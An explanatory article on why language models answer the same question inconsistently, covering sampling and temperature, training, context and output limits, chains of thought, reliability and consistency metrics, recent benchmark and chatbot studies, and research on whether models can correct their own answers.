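# Whether a language model that cannot audit itself can be reliable, and why its reasoning is inconsistent

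## How a language model produces an answer, and where inconsistency could enter

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models. The same chatbot can give different answers to the same question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, lists this among the weaknesses of current systems, alongside false statements.

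People attribute language models' inconsistent reasoning variously to limits on how much text a model can read and write, to training that rewards fluent or pleasing answers, and to skew in the text that models learn from. People also claim that models cannot check themselves, and some conclude that such a program can never be reliable. Judging these claims takes some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

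Suppose a manager pastes a supply contract into a chatbot and asks whether clause 14 permits termination, using the same wording in ten fresh conversations. Seven replies are yes and three are no. If the clause has one correct reading, either three or seven of the replies are wrong.

### Tokens, prediction and sampling

Software first splits the contract and the question into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a single character. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb that 100 tokens make about 75 English words, so a 20,000-word contract is roughly 27,000 tokens.

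The model then repeats a single operation. From all the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model computes again. Each prediction therefore rests on the question plus whatever part of the answer already exists, as *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains. Write $q$ for the question and $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$ for the tokens of the reply. The probability of the whole reply is a product:

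$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q) = p(x_1 \mid q)\; p(x_2 \mid q, x_1)\cdots p(x_n \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

Early tokens therefore affect all the tokens that follow. Once a reply opens with "Yes", the model has to continue from that word, and reasons why clause 14 permits termination become more likely continuations than reasons why it doesn't. This basic procedure has no step for deleting a token, so the model can correct a mistake only by generating more tokens.

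The software usually picks each token by sampling, which means drawing at random, with more likely tokens drawn more often. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because several continuations are plausible, the choice has a random element, and the same question may get different answers.

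A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

$$p_T(x) = \frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}$$

Suppose that the first token of the reply settles the matter in the contract example, and that the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3. At temperature 1 the software draws from those numbers as they stand. At temperature 0.5 "yes" rises to about 0.84, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 0.60. At temperature 0 the software always takes the likeliest token, which here is "yes". (Even then identical inputs may produce different outputs, Anthropic's *Glossary* warns; numerical noise and changes in the service can both have that effect.)

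Lowering the temperature makes the ten replies agree without making the answer any better. If the correct reading of clause 14 is no, a chatbot at temperature 0 will be wrong ten times out of ten, where at temperature 1 it was wrong seven times. Sampling explains why the replies differ, but not why a model with the whole contract in its input gives yes a probability of 0.7 and no a probability of 0.3. The accounts based on token limits, training and data are all attempts to explain that split.

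### Where the probabilities come from

The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) sets this stage out formally. Let $x_{1:k}$ be a string of $k$ tokens from the training data $\mathcal{D}$, $x_{k+1}$ the token that follows it there, and $\theta$ the weights. Pretraining looks for weights that make this quantity, the cross-entropy loss, as small as possible:

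$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x_{1:k+1}\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log p_\theta(x_{k+1}\mid x_{1:k})\big]$$

The loss is small when the model gave a high probability to the token that came next. It is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training text, whether or not that text is true. For example, if a string occurs 100 times in the training text, followed by "may" 70 times and "cannot" 30 times, the best prediction is 0.7 for "may" and 0.3 for "cannot".

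The manager's contract almost certainly never appeared word for word in the training data, so no such frequency exists for it. The model has to generalise from similar passages, and how it does so is much harder to trace than a count. The formula still shows why the make-up of the training text matters, because the model's probabilities are fitted to that text.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but is poor at answering questions or following instructions. Post-training then shapes how it answers, using examples, human preferences or automatically graded tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes several methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on chosen examples. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank outputs, and training moves the model towards outputs like those they ranked higher. Reinforcement learning with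 verifiable rewards suits mathematics and code, where factual correctness matters and a program can often check the result. A program that grades interpretations of clause 14 would be harder to write, so human judgment probably has more influence on those answers.

*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* adopts the view, from earlier work, that common forms of post-training mostly make a useful output more likely on the first try and add little new reasoning ability. If this view is right, post-training in the contract example would have moved probability between two answers the pretrained model could already give.

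Asking a question does not change the weights, so the ten conversations in the example all use the same weights unless the developer updates the model in between.

### The context window and the output limit

The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory, as opposed to the text the model learned from. Everything in the exchange takes up room in the window, including the operator's instructions, the contract, the earlier turns and the reply. Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens, and the manager's contract would fill less than 3% of it.

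When a conversation outgrows the context window, the outcome depends on the software around the model. Anthropic's programming interface rejects an input that is too long. If one of its newer models reaches the end of the window partway through a reply, generation stops there. A chat product can instead drop the oldest text first, or use compaction, which replaces earlier parts of the conversation with a summary. The conversation then continues, and a user could easily fail to notice that the definitions on page 2 of a contract are no longer in the model's input. Anthropic also cautions that accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, so problems can arise even when the whole conversation fits in the window.

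The output limit is the largest number of tokens a model may write in one response. The model's design or its operator sets this limit, which is usually much smaller than the window. Anthropic's models with a million-token window can write up to 128,000 tokens per response, and a business running a chatbot may set a far lower limit to save money.

### Chains of thought

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation in a single round, as Hashim (2026) explains in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. To get further, it writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of its input for the next step. The number of tokens a model may write therefore limits how much of a multi-step question it can work through, as well as the length of its answer. The intermediate steps it writes are called its chain of thought, and a reasoning model is a language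 model trained to write a long one before its final answer. The chain is an incomplete record of the computation, and OpenAI's newer Astra model reportedly does more of its work without writing it down.

A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how writing out reasoning before answering can change the answer. The riddle describes something dark in the morning that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning immediately answered that this was a sugar cube, then explained how a sugar cube fits every line, including the one about darkness. A reasoning system first wrote out what each line suggests, compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and then chose a coffee bean. The sugar cube explanation is an example of early tokens influencing later ones, because it justified an answer the system had already given.

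Chains of thought give inconsistency another way in, because the tokens of the chain come from sampling too. The probability of a final yes is an average over all the chains $c$ that the model might write:

$$P(\text{yes}\mid q) = \sum_c P(c\mid q)\,P(\text{yes}\mid q,c)$$

Suppose that seven in ten chains of reasoning cover only clause 14 and end in a firm yes, while the other three also cover an annex that restricts the clause and end in an equally firm no. The replies will tend to split seven to three, even though no single chain contains any doubt. The manager, who sees only the final word, can't tell this apart from a model that splits its probability between yes and no at the last step.

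The length of the chain also varies. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* gives a range from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. OpenAI also lets developers choose a level of effort, which for some models can be set to none. Anthropic says that whether its models reason before answering, and how deeply, depends on the settings and the complexity of the request. Reasoning tokens count towards the output limit, so a model can reach the limit before it writes any visible answer. OpenAI therefore advises developers new to these models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

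### The three explanations

Token limits may cause a model to err when it must read more text than it can use within its context window, or write more reasoning than its output limit allows. These limits take effect when the model is in use, after training. In the contract example, the annex may have dropped out of the context window, leaving the model to guess its contents. Or the annex may have been in the window, but a tight output limit ended some chains of thought before they reached it.

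According to the optimisation trade-offs explanation, a model errs because training rewarded something other than correctness, such as fluency or the approval of human raters, and the rewarded answer is sometimes wrong. The cause acts through the loss in pretraining and through the rewards in post-training. For example, if raters preferred short, confident replies to ones that worked through an annex, the model would lean towards a quick yes however much room it had to write.

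Finally, data bias means that a model errs because some answers or kinds of case are too common or too rare in the text and examples it learned from to match the questions people ask it. The bias enters when developers collect the data, and it affects both stages of training. If most clauses worded like clause 14 permit termination, and few contracts in the training text remove that right in an annex, the model is more likely to answer yes than no, whatever this contract's annex contains.

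Researchers classify the causes of inconsistency somewhat differently. Song, Han and Goodman (2026), in *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, trace the cognitive biases of language models (systematic departures from rational judgment, resembling those of people) to pretraining data, to the architecture of the model, and to post-training on the preferences of raters who are themselves biased. Architecture covers more than token limits. In the usual design, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, which predisposes a model to let the order of information affect its answer, even when the text is short and the data are balanced. So the three explanations (token limits, skewed examples and rewards for the wrong thing) don't exhaust the possible causes, and the last two can overlap. When raters share a prejudice, one can fairly describe the result as either.

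### Why errors arise and why they survive

Token limits, optimisation trade-offs and data bias all cause errors, and a lack of self-audit lets them persist. A model audits itself when it detects and repairs its own errors without new information from outside. The chatbot has audited itself if it drafts a yes, rereads the contract, finds the restriction in the annex and changes its answer to no, but not if the manager points out the annex.

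A little arithmetic keeps the two apart. Let $e$ be the share of answers that are wrong at first, and $r$ the share of those that the model repairs before it replies. If checking never spoils a correct answer, the share of wrong replies is

$$e\,(1-r)$$

Suppose "no" is the wrong answer in the contract example, so that $e$ is 0.3. Without self-audit, three replies in ten are wrong. A check that catches nine errors in ten reduces this to three in a hundred. But a model that gets one answer in a thousand wrong and never checks anything has an error rate thirty times lower still. Lacking self-audit does not itself cause errors, but it means that the final error rate depends entirely on $e$.

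The four claims can therefore all be true of the same answer, and showing that one is true does not rule out the others. The training text may bias the model towards one answer, raters' preference for confident answers may strengthen that bias, a short output limit may cut off the chain of thought that would have corrected it, and any later checks may miss the error.

A single cause can affect both how often a model makes errors and how often it corrects them. An output limit that cuts a chain of thought short can cause an error and prevent the check that would have found it. Training that rewards confident replies may make wrong answers more likely and retractions less likely. So if relaxing an output limit reduces the number of wrong answers in an experiment, that result doesn't show whether the model made fewer errors or corrected more of them.

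## What reliability means, and how consistent current models are

If the correct answer about clause 14 is yes, the manager's chatbot was right in seven conversations out of ten, which is an accuracy of 70% on that one question. Reliability is a stronger property than accuracy because it requires correct answers every time over a stated range of tasks and conditions. The range is an essential part of the definition, since no system is reliable at everything. A chatbot could be reliable on termination clauses in short English supply contracts but very poor on Scottish leases.

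Researchers don't all define reliability this way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar definition, which is whether a model consistently produces correct outputs. Engineers require more. According to *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026), a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence, which may no longer hold once someone changes the model, the prompt or the tools. Unlike most tests, this approach counts a correct answer that follows from invalid reasoning as a failure, and it counts a system as behaving reliably when it notices a gap in its reasoning and declines to answer. By this standard, the chatbot would have behaved reliably if it had replied that it couldn't tell without the annex.

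Psychologists mean something weaker by "reliable". They call a test reliable if it measures consistently, and treat whether it measures the right thing as a separate question, called validity. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to language models, makes the same distinction. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too heavy is reliable in the psychologist's sense, but not in the manager's, because the manager needs the answer to be right.

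### Accuracy, consistency, robustness and calibration

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Suppose a chatbot reads 90% of contracts correctly. If all its mistakes are on contracts with an annex, it is reliable on the others, and a manager can send the ones with an annex to a lawyer. If its mistakes can fall on any contract, it isn't reliable on any kind of contract, though its accuracy is still 90%. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) starts from this weakness of accuracy.

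Consistency means giving the same answer to the same or an equivalent question. A consistent model can still be unreliable, like the chatbot that misreads clause 14 ten times out of ten at temperature 0. But when a question has one right answer, a model that always gives it is also consistent.

A robust model performs just as well when conditions change, such as when a user words the question differently or a tool returns its data in another format. Rabanser and colleagues measure robustness to rewording by dividing accuracy on the reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, with a maximum score of 1. A model that solves 40% of tasks in either wording therefore scores 1, even if rewording turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right.

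A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but 40% of its answers are wrong and its confidence doesn't distinguish them from the right ones. The ability to separate right answers from wrong ones by confidence is called discrimination. A reliable model can also be poorly calibrated, for example if it is always right but always states 70% confidence.

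### Kinds of inconsistency

The manager has seen the simplest kind of inconsistency, in which the same question gets different answers in separate runs. Rewording a question can also change the answer. The chatbot might answer yes to "Does clause 14 permit termination?" and no to "Can we end this contract under clause 14?". It can give conflicting answers to logically linked questions, for example by saying in one reply that the customer can leave at any time and in another that the customer is bound until December. It can contradict itself within a single chain of thought, for instance by quoting the restriction in the annex and then concluding that there are no restrictions. Within one conversation, it may also change a yes to a no just because the manager asked whether it was sure.

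A model at temperature 0 may give exactly the same output each time it gets the same prompt and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. Most of the good measurements test repeated runs, partly because those tests are easy to set up.

### Scoring repeated attempts

Let $p$ be the chance that a model gets a particular question right, and suppose that its attempts at that question are independent. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, and the chance that all $k$ are right, are

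$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k \qquad\qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

With $p = 0.7$ and four attempts, pass@4 is $1 - 0.3^4$, about 99%, and pass^4 is $0.7^4$, about 24%. The same model can therefore look nearly perfect or rather poor, depending on the measure. Pass@4 is the relevant measure when something can pick out the successful attempt, as a proof checker can in mathematics. A customer who asks a chatbot once and acts on the reply has no such checker, and a business that answers thousands of customers should care more about pass^4.

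Rabanser and colleagues wanted a measure of consistency that does not reward a model simply for being more accurate. They run each of $T$ tasks several times and note the share of runs in which the model succeeds, $p_1$ for the first task, $p_2$ for the second and so on. Outcome consistency is then the average

$$\frac{(2p_1-1)^2+(2p_2-1)^2+\dots+(2p_T-1)^2}{T}$$

The formula comes from the variance of an outcome that is either success or failure. That variance is $p(1-p)$, which is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. Dividing by 0.25 and subtracting from one gives $1-4p(1-p)$, which equals $(2p-1)^2$. Take three tasks with five runs each. The model solves one task five times, another four times and the last never. Their scores are 1, 0.36 and 1, so outcome consistency is about 0.79. The task it never solves counts as fully consistent, as it should. (An early version of the paper stated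 this calculation wrongly, so older accounts of it may differ.)

A model that succeeds half the time at random should score 0, but in five runs it can't succeed exactly two and a half times, and its expected score is 0.2. Low scores from only a few runs therefore tend to overstate how consistent a model is.

For a whole benchmark, each of these scores is averaged over the questions. Two models with the same accuracy can get very different averages. Suppose Model A has a 90% chance of being right on each of ten questions, while Model B always gets the same nine right and the tenth wrong.

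| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| pass@4 | 99.99% | 90% |
| pass^4 | 66% | 90% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Asking the same question several times will often expose a problem in Model A but never in Model B. Real models lie somewhere between the two, and comparing a model's accuracy with its pass^k shows roughly where.

### Elementary questions

Google DeepMind published the best recent data for such a comparison in November 2026. Its benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, contains 544 prompts that most people find easy. In one, the model must name the colour of the third letter of each word on a neon sign, in order. In another, it must count how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

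Kelly and colleagues began with failures that people had shared on social media after new models were released, and identified 23 separate skills from a pilot set of 500 prompts. They then wrote new questions, each aimed at one skill. Each question had to be easy to explain, solvable without expertise, and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. At least one of five models from earlier in 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, also had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. This left 321 candidates. The final benchmark has 136 families of questions in 20 categories. Each family has one original question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic.

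Under family pass^4, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, so one wrong answer in sixteen loses the family. The models worked on single questions rather than long tasks, without web search or code. The five best of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try and solved every family at least once. But on family pass^4 they scored 80.5% to 92.4%, averaging 85.8%.

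*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first on both measures, with 97.8% of single answers and 92.4% of families right. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% on families, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%. These scores reflect a demanding test, since the models, including the weakest, could solve at least 98.5% of families on some attempt.

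If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, sixteen answers would all be right about 61% of the time ($0.97^{16}$). At Astra's 97.8%, the figure would be 70%. The observed scores are much higher, so the failures must be concentrated on particular prompts and families. The estimation method makes little difference. Faisal reports six samples per prompt, which allow the usual estimate of pass^4, the share of all possible sets of four answers in which every answer is right. For example, a prompt with five right answers out of six would score 5/15, or one third. If answers were independent, this estimate would still average 61%.

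The published figures also reveal how concentrated the failures are. Sixteen answers from Astra contain on average $16 \times 0.022$, or about 0.35, wrong ones. But only 7.6% of families fail, and all the wrong answers have to be in those. Hence

$$\text{wrong answers per failed family} = \frac{16 \times 0.022}{0.076} \approx 4.6$$

If errors were independent, families with at least one wrong answer would average about 1.2 wrong answers out of sixteen. The average for the top five models together is about 3.4, assuming a single-try accuracy of 97%. So when one of these models fails on a family, it usually gets several answers wrong but most of them right. Astra behaves mostly like Model B, but more like Model A on a small number of families. The exact value deserves little weight because it rests on only about ten families (7.6% of 136).

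Much of this concentration comes from questions with images. Kelly and colleagues attribute about 73% of the wrong answers to errors of visual perception, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text and symbols. Misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. The manager's contract is text, so the benchmark's overall failure rate probably exaggerates how often a leading model would fail on similarly difficult questions about clause 14.

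The choice of questions also exaggerates it. At least one recent model had already failed each question, so a 2% error rate here does not mean a 2% error rate on easy questions in general. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the benchmark kept only original questions that at least three of four raters had got right. The best models are therefore more accurate than the average rater, even on questions selected because models had failed them. It is unclear whether people would do better than the models on the sixteen-answer test, because that depends on how their errors cluster, which a single attempt can't show.

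### Agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by searching the web or changing a booking. Consistency is harder for agents because they take many steps, and a difference in an early step can change the rest of the task.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that involve browsing, files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles simulated customer service requests and can issue refunds or cancel flights. The researchers ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions in five ways, made tools fail one time in five, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. Afterwards, they asked each agent how confident it was that it had succeeded.

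Outcome consistency was low for every model. Agents that could solve a task often failed when given identical instructions again. Ordinary sampling can't explain this for most non-reasoning models, because the researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever they could. Reasoning models ran at their default settings because users can't change their temperature. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders, and the amount of computation they used varied considerably.

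Overall reliability, which the paper defines as the average of its scores for consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly across models released over 24 months. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost absent on GAIA. Predictability covers calibration and discrimination. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stayed about level and got worse in some of the newest models. An agent could therefore estimate its overall success rate accurately and still be poor at identifying which runs failed.

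The agents coped well with broken tools and changed data formats. They did worse, and differed more from one another, when someone merely reworded the instructions. The paper describes this result as counterintuitive. One possible reason is that a failed tool returns an error message, so the agent can tell something has gone wrong, whereas a reworded instruction comes with no warning.

Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more between runs. The formula for outcome consistency could also explain this. A model that fails a task five times out of five scores 1, so a weak model can score high by failing every time, while a stronger model scores lower once it sometimes succeeds. Reading outcome consistency together with accuracy avoids mistaking consistent failure for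 reliability.

Humanity's First Exam measured reliability differently, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. Its family pass^4 ranged from 18.6% for the weakest model to 92.4% for the best, but pass^4 rises with accuracy, whereas Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures to exclude it. Single questions about a picture or a short text are also much less demanding than changing bookings over a long exchange. Better models have probably become more reliable in the sense of being right every time, and most of that improvement probably came from being right more often.

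The agent results have three limitations. The study ran the models with only one piece of surrounding software for each benchmark, and different software might give different results. Of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, 24 contained errors such as wrong answer keys, which left 26 for the main analysis. The newest models it tested include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since.

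### Chatbots asked the same question again

Mesut Cicek of Washington State University and colleagues ran an experiment much like the manager's. They took 719 hypotheses from papers in business journals and asked ChatGPT ten times, in identical words, whether research supported each one. The study appeared in *Rutgers Business Review*, and SciTechDaily's *ChatGPT Was Asked the Same Question 10 Times. The Answers Kept Changing* gives the main figures. The free ChatGPT-3.5 was right 76.5% of the time in 2024, and ChatGPT-5 mini was right 80% of the time in 2025. Answers were consistent for about 73% of the hypotheses. For some of the others, ChatGPT answered true five times and false five times.

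The coverage makes one of these results sound worse than it is. HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026) gives ChatGPT a score of 60%, but that is the 80% after an adjustment for guessing, on the assumption that a guess is right half the time. In another respect the results are worse than they sound. ChatGPT correctly identified only 16.4% of the false hypotheses. Let $s$ be the share of hypotheses that research did support. Even if ChatGPT had been right about every one of those, its accuracy could be no higher than

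$$s + 0.164\,(1-s)$$

For this to reach 76.5%, $s$ must be at least 72%, and to reach 80% it must be at least 76%. A program that always answered "true" would have scored at least 72%, not far below ChatGPT, with perfect consistency. Such a program is a less obvious example of the model that is wrong the same way every time. Much of ChatGPT's consistency on these hypotheses may have come from a tendency to answer "true".

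The study is good evidence that the free chatbots of 2024 and 2025 gave conflicting answers when asked the same question repeatedly. ChatGPT-3.5 is long obsolete and ChatGPT-5 mini was a small model even when new, so the 73% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for the leading models of late 2026.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes a test of newer products by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity. Its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026, and marked the replies by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate throughout, and no chatbot repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive topics. Answers were clearly inconsistent in only a handful of cases, including one in which a chatbot abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

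TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the five chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. In one of its examples, several chatbots were asked when England last won a major football trophy and answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer is 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship. In another example, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister on 15 September, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July.

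Questioning a live product every day is closer to ordinary use than a laboratory test is, but it makes the causes of changed answers harder to separate. An answer may change from one day to the next because of sampling, different search results, or an update to the model. The correct answer can also change, as it did for the prime minister, and a chatbot that kept giving its old answer would then be wrong. With 22 questions, the report provides better evidence that such failures occur than of how often they do.

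### Rewording, linked questions, reasoning steps and conversations

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reworded questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The accuracy of six models fell by 7.0 percentage points on average, and by 19.8 points on law and on ethics. The paper interprets the drop as a sign that the models had partly learned the surface form of the questions, many of which had leaked into training data. On average, at least 7% of the outcomes changed, and more if rewording also turned some wrong answers right, as it usually does.

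*Large Language Model Psychometrics* also reviews psychological tests in which small changes to the form of a prompt or the order of the options systematically shift the answers. But some advanced models give stable responses to personality questionnaires across settings. The review calls the findings mixed, and they depend on the model, the trait and the format of the test.

Unlike the other tests, logically linked questions can expose an error without an answer key. If a model puts event A before event B, B before C, and C before A, at least one of the three answers is false, whatever the actual dates. But answers can be consistent and still all be wrong. A chatbot that misreads clause 14 and then answers every related question in line with the misreading will pass.

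Inconsistency between the steps of one chain of reasoning is harder to score, since someone has to judge the steps as well as the answer. Full Fact's test produced an example with one wrong step. On 4 August Gemini gave 12,210 as the number of migrants who had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. Fact-checkers worked out that Gemini had taken the total up to 1 August, 14,526, and subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals of 1 August, an error that a test of the arithmetic alone would have missed. Pan and colleagues suggest comparing the key intermediate claims across repeated runs, though this would also miss an error that the model made every time.

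For conversations, Pan and colleagues point to work by Li, Krishnan and Padman that uses survival analysis, the statistics of how long patients live or machines last, to measure how many turns pass before a model under pressure from the other party first contradicts itself. An abrupt change of topic sharply raises the risk at the next turn, and a fitted statistical model can be used to predict a contradiction before it happens. Those dialogues were adversarial, so the risk may be much lower when a manager merely asks "Are you sure?"

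## Whether language models can check their own work

A manager who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" wants it to audit itself by rereading the contract, correcting the answer if it is wrong, and keeping it if it is right. The claim that language models can't do this could mean several things. It could mean that a model does badly when asked to review a finished answer, or that it fails to catch mistakes while writing its chain of thought. It could also mean that training can't teach a model to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, or that nothing in its internal computation separates a sound answer from a doubtful one. These are separate claims, and the experimental evidence differs between them.

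### The arithmetic of a review

Real checks sometimes spoil correct answers, which the formula $e(1-r)$ for errors that survive checking does not account for. Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 questions about contracts and gets 900 right. It then reviews every answer, fixing 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling only 5% of the right ones. That repairs 30 answers but spoils 45, so accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%.

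Let $a$ be the accuracy before the review, $s$ the share of right answers that the model keeps, and $f$ the share of wrong answers that it finds and fixes. Then

$$\text{accuracy after review} = a\,s + (1-a)\,f$$

which in the example is $0.90 \times 0.95 + 0.10 \times 0.30 = 0.885$. The review helps only if it repairs more answers than it spoils, so that $(1-a)f > a(1-s)$, or

$$\frac{f}{1-s} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

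The same checking ability can help a weak model and hurt a strong one. For checking to improve a model that is 90% accurate, the share of wrong answers it corrects must be more than nine times the share of right answers it spoils. At 98% accuracy, roughly what the best models score on single questions in Humanity's First Exam, the factor is 49.

Solving for $a$ gives a break-even accuracy:

$$a^* = \frac{f}{f+1-s}$$

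In the example $a^*$ is $0.30/0.35$, or about 86%. The review raises a model's accuracy if it starts below that level and lowers it if it starts above. Repeating the review lowers the stronger model's accuracy further, because each round multiplies the distance from $a^*$ by $s-f$, here 0.65. If the two rates stay the same, accuracy falls from 90% to 88.5%, then to 87.5%, and continues towards 86%.

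### Asking a model to review its answer

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the standard early test of intrinsic self-correction, which it defines as a model's attempt to correct its first answer without outside feedback. The models answered a question, looked for problems in the answer, and answered again. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost about a point on the same problems, but on a test of common sense its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

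Earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues reproduced some of them and found that they depended on the answer key. The earlier experimenters had stopped the process as soon as the model's answer matched the key, which fixes $s$ at 1, so accuracy could not fall. GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3% with the key but fell to 74.7% after two reviews without it. Another reported gain came from a first prompt that left out some of the instructions. When the first prompt included them all, first answers scored 81.8% and reviewed answers 75.1%.

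Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. They listed three exceptions: tasks unusually suited to checking, tasks with reliable outside feedback, and models fine-tuned on a large scale to correct themselves. They concluded that the main obstacle was noticing errors, which was harder for models than fixing them.

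Later work on ordinary (non-reasoning) models fits that diagnosis. When five such models reviewed their answers to the materials science problems in *MatSciBench* (2025), they made 342 right answers wrong and 233 wrong answers right. In about 70% of the cases where a right answer became wrong, the model had reported an error that wasn't there. Review did less damage on harder questions, as expected, because there were fewer right answers to change.

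Results with newer models are more mixed. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models on tasks that differ in how easily a model can check an answer. One was SAT, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that a logical formula holds. Finding such a setting can be very hard, but checking one only means going through the formula's conditions. On average, review removed about two thirds of the errors on SAT, and it spoiled very few right answers. On BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the gains were smaller, and two of the five models lost accuracy on the multiple-choice part. Tasks within BBEH that were easier to check tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.65. (Two language models, not people, rated how easy the tasks were to check.)

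Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 models whose weights anyone can download. The tests were GSM8K, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage), and a set of questions about cause and correlation. Having the models review their own answers lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

Both studies report how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, which is enough to work out $s$, $f$ and the break-even accuracy.

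| Model and test | Before ($a$) | Right answers kept ($s$) | Wrong answers fixed ($f$) | Break-even ($a^*$) | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT (Stav and colleagues) | 75.6% | 100% | 74% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH multiple choice (Stav and colleagues) | 35.0% | 62% | 20% | 34% | 34.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, BBEH open questions (Stav and colleagues) | 80.9% | 99.5% | 9% | 95% | 82.3% |
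| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K (Zhang) | 17.4% | 81% | 35% | 65% | 43.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, BoolQ (Zhang) | 89.3% | 95% | 35% | 87% | 88.2% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, but the smaller one changed more than three times as large a share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its score still rose 25 points, while the larger model's fell by one point, because the smaller model had so few right answers to lose. Its starting score of 17.4% is suspiciously low for grade-school problems. The setup may have given it little room to reason on the first attempt, in which case part of the gain came from having a second attempt rather than from checking.

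Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed less than a tenth of its wrong answers but almost never changed a right one to a wrong one, so checking produced a small net gain even at 81% accuracy. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked its work very well on SAT but poorly on multiple-choice reasoning, which suggests that a model's ability to check its work depends on the task.

The wording of a request to check an answer also affects accuracy. Zhang gave 11 models five instructions on BoolQ, ranging from strongly encouraging them to keep their answer to strongly encouraging them to change it. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral request to double-check lowered it the least, while stronger pressure to switch added more new errors than corrections. A suspicious-sounding "Are you sure?" could therefore do more harm than a neutral one.

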